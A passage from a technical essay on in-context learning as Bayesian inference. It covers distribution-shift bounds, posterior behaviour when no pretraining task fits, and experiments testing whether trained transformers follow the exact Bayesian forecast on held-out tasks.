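most probable answer: (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2

runner-up: (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2

where δ is tiny. The two probabilities have the same total as before, so qₙ is still a valid distribution, but the runner-up is now slightly ahead.

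The KL divergence between p and qₙ over a whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each position, which are zero everywhere except at the altered answer. The change at most roughly halves the probability of any token there, so the log ratio of p to qₙ is at most about log 2, or 0.69. The total divergence is therefore at most about 0.69 times the probability that a pretraining text has the form of an n-example prompt.

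The probability of a text having the required form shrinks quickly as examples are added, because a delimiter must follow every example at the right position. In Xie and colleagues' setting, the probability of moving to a delimiter under any task other than the true one is at most c₂, which is below 1. The probability of a text of the required form with n examples is therefore at most c₂ⁿ. If c₂ is 0.5 and the prompt has 20 examples, the total divergence is below 10⁻⁶ nats.

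Two steps in this argument are easy to strengthen. The first is that the model qₙ depends on n, so it might fail after exactly 20 examples and recover after 21. But one can make the same swap at every length from n upwards. The resulting deviations form a geometric series with a sum of at most about 0.69 × c₂ⁿ/(1 − c₂), so a single model can fail at all of those lengths and still be within ε. The second is that the proof leaves out the true task because a single point has no mass under a continuous prior. With a finite list of tasks, as in GINC, the true task does have mass, but the bound still shrinks exponentially as long as that task has some fixed chance of missing the delimiter each time.

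Xie and colleagues' theorem needs its assumption that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. An excellent fit does not guarantee in-context learning, even with infinite data. This makes it less puzzling that, in the GINC comparison, an LSTM was much more accurate on prompts than a transformer, despite having slightly worse loss.

The proposition doesn't imply that training will produce anything like qₙ. Such a model would have to swap its two best answers on prompts of one form and behave normally on all other text. No one has given a reason why gradient descent would find such a model. Reizinger and colleagues note that even fairly small transformers learn in context, although their losses are only near the optimum. They conclude that an explanation of in-context learning has to include the inductive bias that selects these models from the many with similar losses.

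### A guarantee for tasks that overlap with pretraining

With further assumptions, it is possible to prove that a model will do well on tasks that were rare in pretraining. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study regression, in which a prompt contains n pairs of inputs and outputs followed by a new input. Let π be the prior over tasks in pretraining and μ the distribution of tasks at test time. Their Proposition 2.1 states that

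test error ≤ 4R √[(χ² + 1) E] + 2B

The test error is the average squared distance between the transformer's prediction and the true mean output, over tasks drawn from μ. R bounds the size of the true mean outputs, and the transformer's predictions are clipped to the same range. E is the pretraining gap, the average squared distance between the transformer's prediction and the Bayesian forecast on pretraining tasks. B is the average squared distance between the Bayesian forecast and the true mean output on the test tasks.

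The bound separates two sources of error. The E term limits how far the transformer can depart from the Bayesian forecast, and the B term measures how far that forecast is from the truth.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the shift from the pretraining task distribution π to the test task distribution μ. It is the average of (μ/π)² over pretraining tasks, minus 1. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when μ puts any probability on a set of tasks that has zero probability under π. If the test tasks come from a subset with probability m under π, in the same proportions as in pretraining, then χ² + 1 is 1/m.

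The proof reweights an average. Let Z be the average squared distance between the transformer and the Bayesian forecast on a given task. The average of Z over test tasks equals the average of Z × (μ/π) over pretraining tasks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of two pretraining averages, that of Z² and that of (μ/π)². The second is χ² + 1. Both predictions lie between −R and R, so Z is at most 4R² and the average of Z² is at most 4R²E. The average of Z over test tasks is therefore at most 2R √[(χ² + 1) E]. Converting distances from the Bayesian forecast into distances from the truth then doubles both terms.

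Suppose R is 1 and the pretraining gap is 10⁻⁴. If the test tasks come from a subset of the prior, dividing by m works for squared error as it did for log loss, and gives a limit of 2E/m instead of the square-root term.

| χ² divergence | Mass of the subset | Square-root term | 2E/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 4 | 2 |
| Infinite | 0 | No limit | No limit |

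Predictions and true means both lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore already uninformative at a divergence of 9,999, well before the overlap disappears. The square root makes the bound loose, and the simpler calculation is better for a plain subset, but the chi-squared version also covers shifts in which the ratio μ/π has no upper limit.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can make the pretraining gap arbitrarily small, if training finds the weights with the lowest loss. Enough model size and data can therefore offset any finite divergence, but a larger divergence requires more of them. If the divergence rises from 0 to 9,999, the gap has to fall from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ to keep the square-root term at 0.04.

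In their simulations, a 24-layer transformer did better than such calculations might suggest. It was pretrained on functions with certain coefficients drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, then tested on functions with those coefficients drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Its errors stayed close to those without the shift. Restricting one coefficient this way doubles χ² + 1, so restricting ten would raise it to 1,024.

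The guarantee covers an average over many test tasks, which limits what it implies for one user with one task. Under a continuous prior, any single task has probability zero, so if every test prompt came from the same regression function, the divergence would be infinite, even if that function were typical of pretraining.

Comparing distributions of prompts instead of tasks can keep the divergence finite, because with noisy outputs a task outside the prior can produce prompts that pretraining tasks could also have produced. The same proof works, but the divergence grows quickly with the number of examples. In the simplest case, pretraining has a single task, the noise is normal, and the test task's outputs are one standard deviation higher everywhere. Then χ² + 1 equals eⁿ after n examples, which is 148 after five and about 22,000 after ten. With the same R and E as before, the square-root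 term is 0.49 after five examples, and by ten it exceeds the largest possible error. More examples give more evidence about the task, but they also make the prompt less like anything in pretraining, which weakens this guarantee that the model follows Bayes.

### A guarantee based on smoothness

Overlap is a demanding requirement for numerical inputs. If every pretraining input were 0 and every test input were 0.01, the two distributions would not overlap, but we would still expect a sensible model to cope. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) accounts for this closeness by using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01, while the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

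Their Theorem 3.4 applies when the inputs change but the tasks and the noise stay the same. It concerns the Bayes gap, the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the Bayesian forecast. In its simplest form, for prompts of one length, it states that

change in the Bayes gap ≤ 2(B₁ + B₂)(L + Λ)W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between pretraining prompts and test prompts, B₁ bounds the model's predictions, and B₂ bounds the true functions. Two smoothness constants replace overlap. L limits how fast the Bayesian forecast can change with the prompt, and Λ does the same for the network.

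The proof pairs each test prompt with a nearby pretraining prompt. The network's prediction and the Bayesian forecast each change little between the two prompts, so if they are close to each other at the pretraining prompt, they must still be fairly close at the test prompt. Because the outputs are bounded, this also limits the squared distance between prediction and forecast, and a standard theorem about Wasserstein distance extends that limit from pairs of prompts to averages.

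Suppose both output bounds are 1 and no task has a slope steeper than 1. Wakayama and Suzuki show that the distance between prompts is then at most three times the distance between inputs, so moving the inputs by 0.01 moves the prompts by at most 0.03. If L + Λ = 5, the Bayes gap changes by at most 4 × 5 × 0.03 = 0.6. The gap cannot exceed 4, so the theorem is informative only when (L + Λ)W is below 1.

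A given network may or may not be smooth enough for this to help. The networks in the theorem encode each example as a list of features, average the lists, and pass the average to a decoder along with the new input. In the theory, the smoothness constants can grow with the number of features, because a close approximation to the Bayesian forecast may need a steeper network. With one-dimensional inputs and 100 features, Λ can be on the order of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. A shift of more than about a thousandth could then make the guarantee uninformative. A trained network may be far smoother than this, and Wakayama and Suzuki suggest limiting its sensitivity directly, for instance by constraining the size of its weight matrices.

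The theorem also requires a Bayesian forecast at inputs that pretraining never contained, which is possible if each task is treated as a function defined at every input. If all pretraining inputs lie between 0 and 1, a family of straight lines and a family of lines that bend after 1 produce the same data. Since p doesn't determine which family to use, choosing one is a reference extension in the earlier sense. Smoothness limits how much the choice matters near the pretraining inputs, but the possible differences grow with distance from them.

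The assumption about L is stronger than it looks, because it requires that changing one of k examples shift the Bayesian forecast by at most an amount proportional to 1/k. The cities example shows how this can fail. Suppose a prompt lists 99 countries whose capital is also their largest city, followed by "Turkey, Ankara". The probability of Ottawa for Canada is 0.70, the same as with only two such countries. Replacing Ankara with Istanbul changes only one of the 100 examples but lowers that probability to 0.13.

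Wakayama and Suzuki give conditions under which the assumption holds with high probability for several kinds of regression. The functions must be bounded and smooth, the prior over their coefficients must not have heavy tails, and the inputs must vary in every direction. When pretraining mixes several families of tasks, the examples must also be strong enough evidence for one family that no single example can change which family is most likely. Prompts from a pretraining task usually meet this last condition once they are long enough.

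The entries in a prompt from an unsupported task may never decisively favour one supported task over another. Under the alphabetical rule, some entries favour the capital task and others favour the largest-city task, and each informative entry changes the odds by a factor of nine. If the two kinds of entry are about equally common, the odds can keep returning to near balance however long the list becomes, and a single entry can then reverse the forecast.

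## Calculating the Bayesian prediction when no pretraining task fits

The alphabetical rule can keep the posterior swinging between two wrong tasks. For many other unsupported tasks, one supported task fits the examples better than the others, and the posterior settles on it as the prompt grows. Statisticians call it misspecification when no task in the prior generated the data. Their results on misspecification let us calculate the Bayesian forecast for an unsupported task, then check whether it is any good and whether trained networks follow it.

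### The closest wrong task

Suppose the examples in a prompt are independent draws from a distribution g that is not among the pretraining tasks. As in Xie and colleagues' analysis, the average log-likelihood ratio per example decides between two tasks, θ₁ and θ₂, in a long prompt. By the law of large numbers, the average for θ₁ over θ₂ approaches its expected value under g, which is

KL(g ‖ θ₂) − KL(g ‖ θ₁)

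If θ₁ is closer to g in KL divergence, this is positive, so the odds of θ₁ grow exponentially with the number of examples. For a finite list of tasks, this is nearly the whole proof that the posterior concentrates on the closest one. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), the result requires every task to have a positive prior and a finite divergence from g, and one task to be closer to g than all the others. Requiring finite divergence excludes unsupported prompts, which have no posterior.

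The general theory goes back to *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), in which Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior is eventually confined to a particular set of tasks. If the set contains more than one task, the posterior need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the closest task even in infinite families, provided that the prior puts enough probability near that task and the family is not too complex. These theorems assume independent examples, which are rare in text, but Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives conditions for convergence when the data have complicated dependencies.

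### Two biased coins and a fair one

A small example comes from Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*. The prior contains two coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.6, and the prompt records tosses of a fair coin. Let the two coins be equally likely at the start. A head multiplies the odds of the 0.6 coin by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. With a fair coin, the log odds therefore rise by an average of

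½ log 2 + ½ log(4/7) ≈ 0.067 nats per toss

This is also the difference between the two divergences from a fair coin, 0.087 for the 0.3 coin and 0.020 for the 0.6 coin. For prompts with exactly as many heads as tails, Bayes' rule gives the following:

| Tosses | Odds of the 0.6 coin | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.498 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 28 to 1 | 0.590 |
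| 100 | 794 to 1 | 0.600 |

The forecast is almost perfect after ten tosses, then gets worse with more evidence. It settles 0.1 away from the true probability, and the excess loss levels off at 0.020 nats per toss. Only the confidence in the wrong coin grows exponentially, although Müller and colleagues describe such predictors as becoming exponentially worse.

Individual runs vary considerably around these figures. After 100 tosses the standard deviation of the log odds is 6.3, nearly as large as the accumulated drift of 6.7. The 0.3 coin is ahead in about 14% of runs, and in about 4% it has more than 99% of the posterior. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how long the worse coin can stay ahead when the two are more evenly matched. If the true coin is fair and the prior contains coins of 0.42 and 0.6, the posterior must eventually concentrate on the 0.42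 coin because it is closer. After 1,000 tosses, however, the 0.6 coin still has over 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of datasets, and that share does not fall below 1% for good until after 11,000 tosses. The classical theorem describes the limit as the number of tosses grows, and a prompt of ordinary length may be far from that limit.

Ferenc Huszár removes the drift altogether in a research note, *A Research Question*. The two coins in the prior now land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3, so they are equally far from a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them:

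log odds = (heads − tails) × log 2

With fair tosses, the difference between heads and tails follows a random walk. After n tosses it is typically around √n, so odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of one coin are not unusual after 100 tosses. The leading coin has less than 99% of the posterior in 52% of runs of 100 tosses, but in only 6% of runs of 10,000. The walk also keeps returning to zero, so the lead keeps changing however long the sequence, which is the failure to converge that Berk warned about. Yang and Zhu found that with a similar prior, on coins of 0.4 and 0.6, fewer than 1% of datasets of a million tosses leave both coins with more than 1% of the posterior.

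The forecast is therefore usually near 1/3 or 2/3, although an equal average of the two coins would give the correct value, 1/2. Bayes' rule shifts weight toward one coin because, in pretraining, a single coin produces each whole sequence. Equal weights would be correct at every toss if one of the two coins were picked at random each time, but no task in this prior works that way. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) makes the more general point that when the prior leaves out the truth, Bayesian averaging can predict worse than some other weighting of the same models.

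Huszár asks what a transformer trained on these sequences will do with fair tosses. It could match exact Bayes, do better or produce nonsense, since pretraining doesn't determine which. The calculation supports this. In pretraining, about one in 4,500 sequences of 100 tosses contains exactly 50 heads. For 1,000 tosses and 500 heads, it is about one in 10²⁷, so the training loss hardly depends on the forecast after a prompt like that. Finding out what a network does after such a prompt takes experiments like those in the next section.

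### When the closest task loses

With a large family of tasks, the posterior may fail to concentrate on the closest task. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted polynomials to data for which the best prediction was always zero. About half the points had inputs spread between −1 and 1 and outputs of zero plus noise. The rest lay exactly at (0, 0). Every polynomial in the prior assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, so all of them were wrong, and the flat line at zero was the closest. But as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, which predicted the outputs badly.

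Surprisingly, the averaged forecast had a lower log loss than the flat line. An average of many curves is a different distribution from any one of them, and it can be narrow where the curves agree and wide where they disagree. This probably lets it imitate noise that varies with the input. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine for minimizing log loss but poor for making predictions close to the true values. They recommend raising the likelihood to a power below 1 (about 0.4 in one example with 100 points), so that each data point counts for less. They also found that a single high-dimensional model eventually recovers, but only with vastly more data than a correct model would need.

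Even in simple regression, then, the nearest pretraining task does not always give the Bayesian prediction. Computing the posterior itself is safer, and this is possible when the list of tasks is finite.

### Predictions that match no function in pretraining

Müller and colleagues calculated the Bayesian prediction for several families of functions and compared it with the predictions of trained transformers. Each prompt contained up to 100 input-output pairs. To generate the pairs, they picked a function at random from a large finite list and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its values. The transformers processed the pairs as an unordered set.

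One transformer was trained only on step functions, which jump once from a lower level to a higher one. When its prompt contained points along a sloping line, it predicted a smooth rise. The exact posterior predictive does the same because it averages over many possible positions for the jump. If the jump is equally likely to be anywhere between inputs 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the average rises in a straight line between them.

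Another transformer was pretrained on sine curves with the same frequency but different horizontal shifts. Given data from a sine curve of another frequency, it predicted a nearly flat line. The exact Bayesian prediction was also flat, because the data left the shift uncertain and the peaks of some possible curves cancelled the troughs of others. The network was therefore giving the correct average under its prior, although its prediction alone could look like a failure to detect any pattern.

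A transformer trained on a mixture of sine curves and straight lines was prompted with a slightly tilted sine curve. It predicted a tilted sine curve, which agreed fairly well with the exact posterior prediction. If the posterior is split between a sine curve and a line, the average has both a wave and a slope, but the wave is flatter than in the data. With a weight of 0.2 on the line, the wave keeps only 80% of its height. The eight best networks all made the wave too tall compared with the exact prediction, and the discrepancy grew with the slope.

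Posterior averaging can fail even when the prior contains functions whose average would fit the data. In an example from Müller and colleagues, the prior allowed steps down as well as up, and they prompted the network with data that rose and then fell. Suppose the outputs are 0.5 in the first third, 1 in the middle third and 0.5 in the last. These outputs are the equal average of two step functions, one that jumps from 0 to 1 where the middle third begins and one that drops from 1 to 0 where it ends.

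Each of these functions is off by 0.5 across both outer thirds. With a noise level of 0.1, each such error lowers the log-likelihood by 12.5 nats. A flat line at 0.67 is never off by that much. After 12 evenly spaced points, its log-likelihood is about 67 nats higher than that of either step function, and the gap grows with more data. Bayes' rule favors tasks that explain the whole prompt on their own, so the exact forecast is far too flat, and the posterior in Huszár's example does not keep its weights equal for the same reason.

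The exact posterior eventually has a similar problem with the tilted sine curves. As the number of examples grows, it concentrates on one function and its forecast gets worse. In Müller and colleagues' test, however, the transformer kept predicting a tilted sine curve. The prompts were no longer than those in training, so unfamiliar length does not explain the difference. The network's departure from Bayes' rule made its predictions more accurate. Even a flexible prior can lead to this kind of overconfidence. When they fitted a Gaussian process, a standard prior over smooth functions, to between 10 and 400 points from a step function, its posterior concentrated more and more on a curve that was too smooth as the number of points grew.

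### Do these results contradict earlier failures?

Müller and colleagues present the tilted sine curves as something that researchers had thought impossible, citing Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. Yadlowsky and colleagues also trained transformers on mixtures of function families. In an early, successful experiment, all the training functions were linear, half with 20 non-zero coefficients and half with two. The network predicted about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. For functions with about four non-zero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two specialised networks.

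Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a network on lines and cosine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, but erratic and not justified by the examples when both contributed substantially. The researchers conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data cover than on any general ability to combine what the network has learned.

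The two experiments are less alike than they seem. Müller and colleagues used a single frequency and amplitude, small slopes and noisy outputs. Yadlowsky and colleagues varied the frequency and amplitude, and their main results used no noise. Without noise, a task gives zero likelihood to any data it does not fit exactly. Except by coincidence, no line or cosine wave passes exactly through several points from a sum in which both are substantial, so the network has no ordinary Bayesian forecast to match. One could define a forecast by taking a limit over shrinking regions around the points, but that would favour waves of extremely high frequency that happen to pass near all of them.

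Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar results with noise, which would make the Bayesian prediction well defined. But they did not calculate the exact posterior, so we cannot tell from their plots whether the network departs from Bayes' rule or follows it to a poor answer. The network made reasonable predictions for sums dominated by one component, which is consistent with Müller and colleagues' results for slight slopes. Together, the papers suggest that averaging can produce a new shape when the data are close to the pretraining functions. Neither gives evidence that the networks learned to add one function to another.

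Yadlowsky and colleagues' other test is stronger evidence that the networks depart from Bayesian prediction. The frequencies of their training waves averaged 1, and fewer than one in ten million, or about 100 of the billion training sequences, fell below 0.01 or above 5. The networks predicted well at moderately rare frequencies but poorly at extremely rare ones. The extremely rare waves are still in the prior, so exact Bayesian inference would identify one from a few noiseless examples and predict it correctly, which the networks did not do.

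### Where networks stop following the exact forecast

Müller and colleagues found a related breakdown in the network trained on steps up and down. They moved the levels in the prompt further apart, which made the data increasingly unlikely under the prior. The network stayed close to the exact forecast at first, but later switched to something like nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the output of the example with the closest input. The exact forecast remained defined throughout, because normal noise makes every finite output possible. The result shows that a network can stop following Bayes' rule well inside the prior's support, although they illustrate this with only one series of prompts and do not measure a general threshold.

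To see what happens outside the support of the training data, researchers trained 100 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The training data contained only two inputs, 0 labelled as class 0 and 1 labelled as class 1. All the networks labelled both correctly, but their predictions for the numbers in between varied widely. The predictions varied much less when the researchers added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs.

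With the noise, Bayes' rule gives a definite prediction for the inputs in between. At 0.6, it assigns class 1 a probability of 0.99995. The experiment used plain classifiers with no examples in a prompt, so it bears on in-context learning only by analogy. It does show the spread to expect when the training distribution does not determine the answer, like the spread across seeds that Reizinger and colleagues found with ungrammatical prompts.

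A network can also fail to match the Bayesian prediction on a prompt that pretraining covers well. Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on coins with biases from 0.01 to 0.99 and gave it prompts in which every toss was a head. The exact Bayesian probability of another head rises from 0.66 after one toss to 0.91 after ten, but the network's prediction did not change. Its attention layers take weighted averages over the examples and have no information about position, and the average of identical items is the same for two items as for fifty. More training could not have fixed this, so a failure to match Bayes' rule does not by itself prove that a prompt is outside what pretraining covers.

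### What a prompt can make an ideal predictor do

The calculations so far start with a prompt and find the prediction. Users often need to do the reverse and find a prompt that produces a desired behaviour. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) ask when such a prompt exists for a predictor that follows Bayes' rule exactly.

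A prompt can always make the predictor imitate a single task from the prior, because a long enough typical sample from the task concentrates the posterior on it. However, the prompt may have to be quite long. Under a uniform prior over coins, the forecast after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The best six-toss prompt for imitating a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 has one head and five tails, which gives a forecast of 0.25. The next few tosses can still change that forecast a lot.

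Prompting is harder when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose the user wants the predictor to behave as if the coin were equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. After four heads and a tail, the right forecast for another head is 0.79, because the 0.8 coin is now 64 times as probable as the other. A predictor with a uniform prior and no prompt gives 0.71. Putting ten heads and ten tails in front moves the forecast further from the target, to 0.56. A prompt with mostly heads would improve forecasts for the 0.8 coin but worsen them for the 0.2 coin. Genewein and colleagues show that no prompt can succeed. From a uniform prior, the posterior always has a single peak, and its variance after n tosses is at most about 1/(4n). More tokens can only narrow that peak, but the target needs two peaks.

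The obstacle arises only with some priors. If the prior contains only Huszár's two coins, any prompt with equally many heads and tails leaves each at 50% probability. An atypical prompt can even make a predictor less certain. If the prior gives 99.9% to a fair coin and 0.1% to one that always lands tails, the two are almost equally probable after ten tails in a row.

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer and an LSTM trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They compared ordinary prompts with soft prompts, which are sequences of input vectors that need not correspond to any token and are optimized for a chosen target by gradient descent. Soft prompts of six vectors made both networks optimal predictors of the coin with bias 0.2, while an exhaustive search over six-token prompts found none that did as well. Neither kind of prompt made the networks optimal for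 the mixture of two coins, even when the soft prompt had 25 vectors, but changing the networks' weights did.

A soft prompt is an extreme case of an unsupported prompt, since its vectors lie outside the alphabet on which p is defined. The theorem about posteriors therefore does not cover it, and its failure on the mixture is an experimental finding. In the same experiments, soft prompts made a transformer with random, untrained weights predict coin tosses surprisingly well for about 50 tosses, the length used in tuning, after which its performance fell quickly. Since that network had no pretraining distribution to infer anything about, inputs can evidently steer a network by pushing its activations into useful states even when they mean nothing under Bayes' rule.

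The other limit is that the prior may lack the task. Genewein and colleagues expect prompting to fail for an ideal predictor if the task is substantially novel, meaning it requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. A coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not novel under a uniform prior, because coins with almost the same bias did come up. A fair coin is novel when the prior contains only the 0.3 and 0.6 coins. A prompt can still make one forecast nearly right without producing the right behaviour afterwards. Five heads and five tails bring the forecast to 0.498, but it drifts away from 0.5 as more tosses arrive.

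How restrictive this is depends on how much the prior contains. An extreme case is Solomonoff's mixture, an idealised prior that gives some weight to every computable distribution. Genewein and colleagues show that for any computable target, including mixtures, some prompt will make Solomonoff's mixture approximate it. But the prompt may have to be extremely long, and longer still if the user needs accuracy over more text. It is an open problem whether short prompts could do the same. They add that for the largest language models it is hard to know what counts as novel, because nobody knows the pretraining distribution explicitly.

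*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to carry out an unsupported task without selecting it. A task with a prior of zero always has a posterior of zero, but a plan may break the task into steps that are all supported. For the alphabetical rule for cities, a model could name the country's capital, then its largest city, and then pick whichever comes first in the alphabet. Each step is a separate inference about a familiar task, provided that pretraining also included alphabetical comparisons.

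Errors accumulate across the steps. If each of the first two steps goes wrong one time in ten and the comparison never does, the final answer is wrong at most one time in five. Tong and colleagues prove an additive bound of this kind, under which one poorly supported step can make the final answer unreliable. They assume the decomposition is given, so the user or some other system has to find it.

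## Testing trained transformers on tasks left out of pretraining

An exact Bayesian predictor can use only the tasks in its prior. If a network does better than this predictor on a left-out task, something other than that prior must account for its answers. Experimenters can look for such cases by choosing which tasks to include in pretraining and which to leave out.

### How the test works

The experimenter chooses the pretraining tasks, so the prior is known. After training, the experimenter prompts the network with examples from a held-out task and compares its prediction with the exact posterior predictive under the actual prior, the posterior predictive under a smoother prior that covers every task of the same general type, and the true function.

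In a simple case, each task multiplies the input by a fixed slope and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Pretraining contains only the slopes −1 and 1, in equal shares. The smoother prior is a normal distribution over all slopes, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every input in the prompt is 1, the two priors predict these slopes:

| Prompt | True slope | Prediction from the two-slope prior | Prediction from the normal prior |
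|---|---|---|---|
| One example, output 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Four examples, average output 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Four examples, average output 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Suppose a network sees four examples from a task with the held-out slope of 0.5. If it predicts a slope near 1, it is following its actual prior. If it predicts 0.47, it is behaving as if it had the smoother prior. An answer far from both would be evidence against both priors. When the true slope is 1, which pretraining did include, the actual prior gives the better answer. A network that predicts 0.94 in that case is less accurate than it could be on its own training distribution, so pretraining tasks are worth testing too.

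Some comparisons cannot separate the hypotheses. With 100 examples from the slope of 0.5, the normal prior predicts 0.499, but so does almost any method of fitting a line. If the list of pretraining slopes is long enough, it covers the range so densely that the two priors agree, and exact Bayes then predicts success on a new slope under either prior. Two predictors can have the same average error while disagreeing on individual prompts, so comparing their predictions is more informative than comparing their error rates.

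### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this test with eight inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. A task is a set of eight coefficients, and the output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus noise with variance 0.25. For each transformer, they drew a fixed list of tasks from a standard normal distribution and trained it only on that list. The longest lists had about a million tasks.

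The exact forecast uses a weighted average of the listed coefficients. Each task's weight is proportional to exp(−2S), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far. The smoother prior is the normal distribution from which the tasks came. Under that prior, Bayes' rule gives ridge regression, which fits the examples by least squares while shrinking the coefficients towards zero:

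w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y the outputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the exact forecast, so they did well on listed tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, they did much better than the exact forecast on new tasks but were somewhat less accurate on the listed ones. With enough tasks, they came close to ridge regression on both.

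Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the amount of training data while keeping the lists of tasks fixed. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the networks away from ridge regression. From 32,768 tasks on, it moved them closer to ridge regression. One would expect more data to move them towards the exact forecast instead, since that forecast minimises the training loss. The networks had plenty of opportunity to learn the list, since even the shortest runs with 32,768 tasks presented each one about 3,900 times.

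This departure from Bayes also has a non-negligible effect on the training loss, unlike the errors on rare prompts discussed earlier. A predictor given the list of 32,768 tasks loses at most log 32,768, or 10.4 nats, over a whole sequence compared with one given the task itself. Ridge regression, which starts from the normal prior, loses about 15 nats over 16 outputs, so on the listed tasks it loses roughly 5 nats more per sequence. The networks minimised squared error, so this figure only indicates the rough size of the gap.

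The list of pretraining tasks also wasn't long enough to explain the result by making the two priors equivalent. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight inputs to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. With about a million tasks, the exact forecast moved further from ridge regression as the number of inputs rose, but the transformers stayed close to ridge regression.

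Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks simply remember the list imprecisely. They replaced each listed task in the prior with a normal distribution around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still outperformed the resulting predictor.

### Generalisation that later disappears

Some networks learn to solve new tasks and then get worse at them. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, repeated the regression experiment and tracked the error on new tasks during training. With lists of 128 to 2,048 tasks, the networks matched ridge regression on new tasks, then declined, ending training somewhere between ridge regression and the exact forecast. With two to eight tasks they never generalised, and with 4,096 or more they generalised without later getting worse.

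Every network might eventually forget, with longer lists only delaying it. Raventós and colleagues tested this possibility in a smaller transformer whose threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. For shorter lists, the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the 0.47th power of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the list nearly doubled the time. Above 1,024 tasks the trend broke, and the networks were still approaching ridge regression after two million steps. This is good evidence for a real threshold, but the runs were finite and the learning rate fell to zero, which could have stopped some networks before they forgot.

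Forgetting makes it harder to attribute a single prior to a network, because the prior that best described the network's predictions changed during training even though the pretraining distribution stayed the same throughout each run.

### New combinations of familiar features

In these regression tests, the held-out tasks came from the same normal distribution as the listed ones. Panwar and colleagues also held back entire classes of functions. Ten inputs give 55 products of two inputs, counting squares. Each class consists of the weighted sums of a particular set of ten of these products. There are about 29 billion such classes, and the pretraining lists contained between 10 and 5,000 of them.

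With ten classes on the list, the network did badly on unseen ones. As the list grew, its error on unseen classes approached that of least squares on all 55 products, and then that of the lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Its error on the listed classes rose until it matched its error on unseen ones. The network had evidently learned that each function uses only a few products, but it was no longer using information about which sets of products appeared in pretraining.

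The functions had no noise, as in Yadlowsky and colleagues' main experiments. Ten coefficients can fit up to ten examples exactly, but with eleven or more, no listed class fits a function from an unseen class, except by coincidence. The network therefore succeeded on some prompts for which the exact forecast is undefined.

### Functions with unfamiliar parts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that transformers were much less flexible when the new functions required different features. They trained separate transformers on linear functions of 20 inputs, weighted sums of the squared inputs, and small neural networks, then tested each on the other two classes. Given enough examples, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its own pretraining class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.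 For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions in effect fitted a linear function to quadratic data.

On new function classes, the error of the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions rose sharply at exactly 20 examples. Only one choice of 20 coefficients fits 20 examples exactly, and those coefficients can be very large when the data come from another class. Bayes' rule with a linear prior gives the same least-squares fit and the same peak in the limit of zero noise. The failures are therefore roughly what a Bayesian predictor with a smooth prior over the pretraining class would produce, although Wang and colleagues did not compute an exact posterior.

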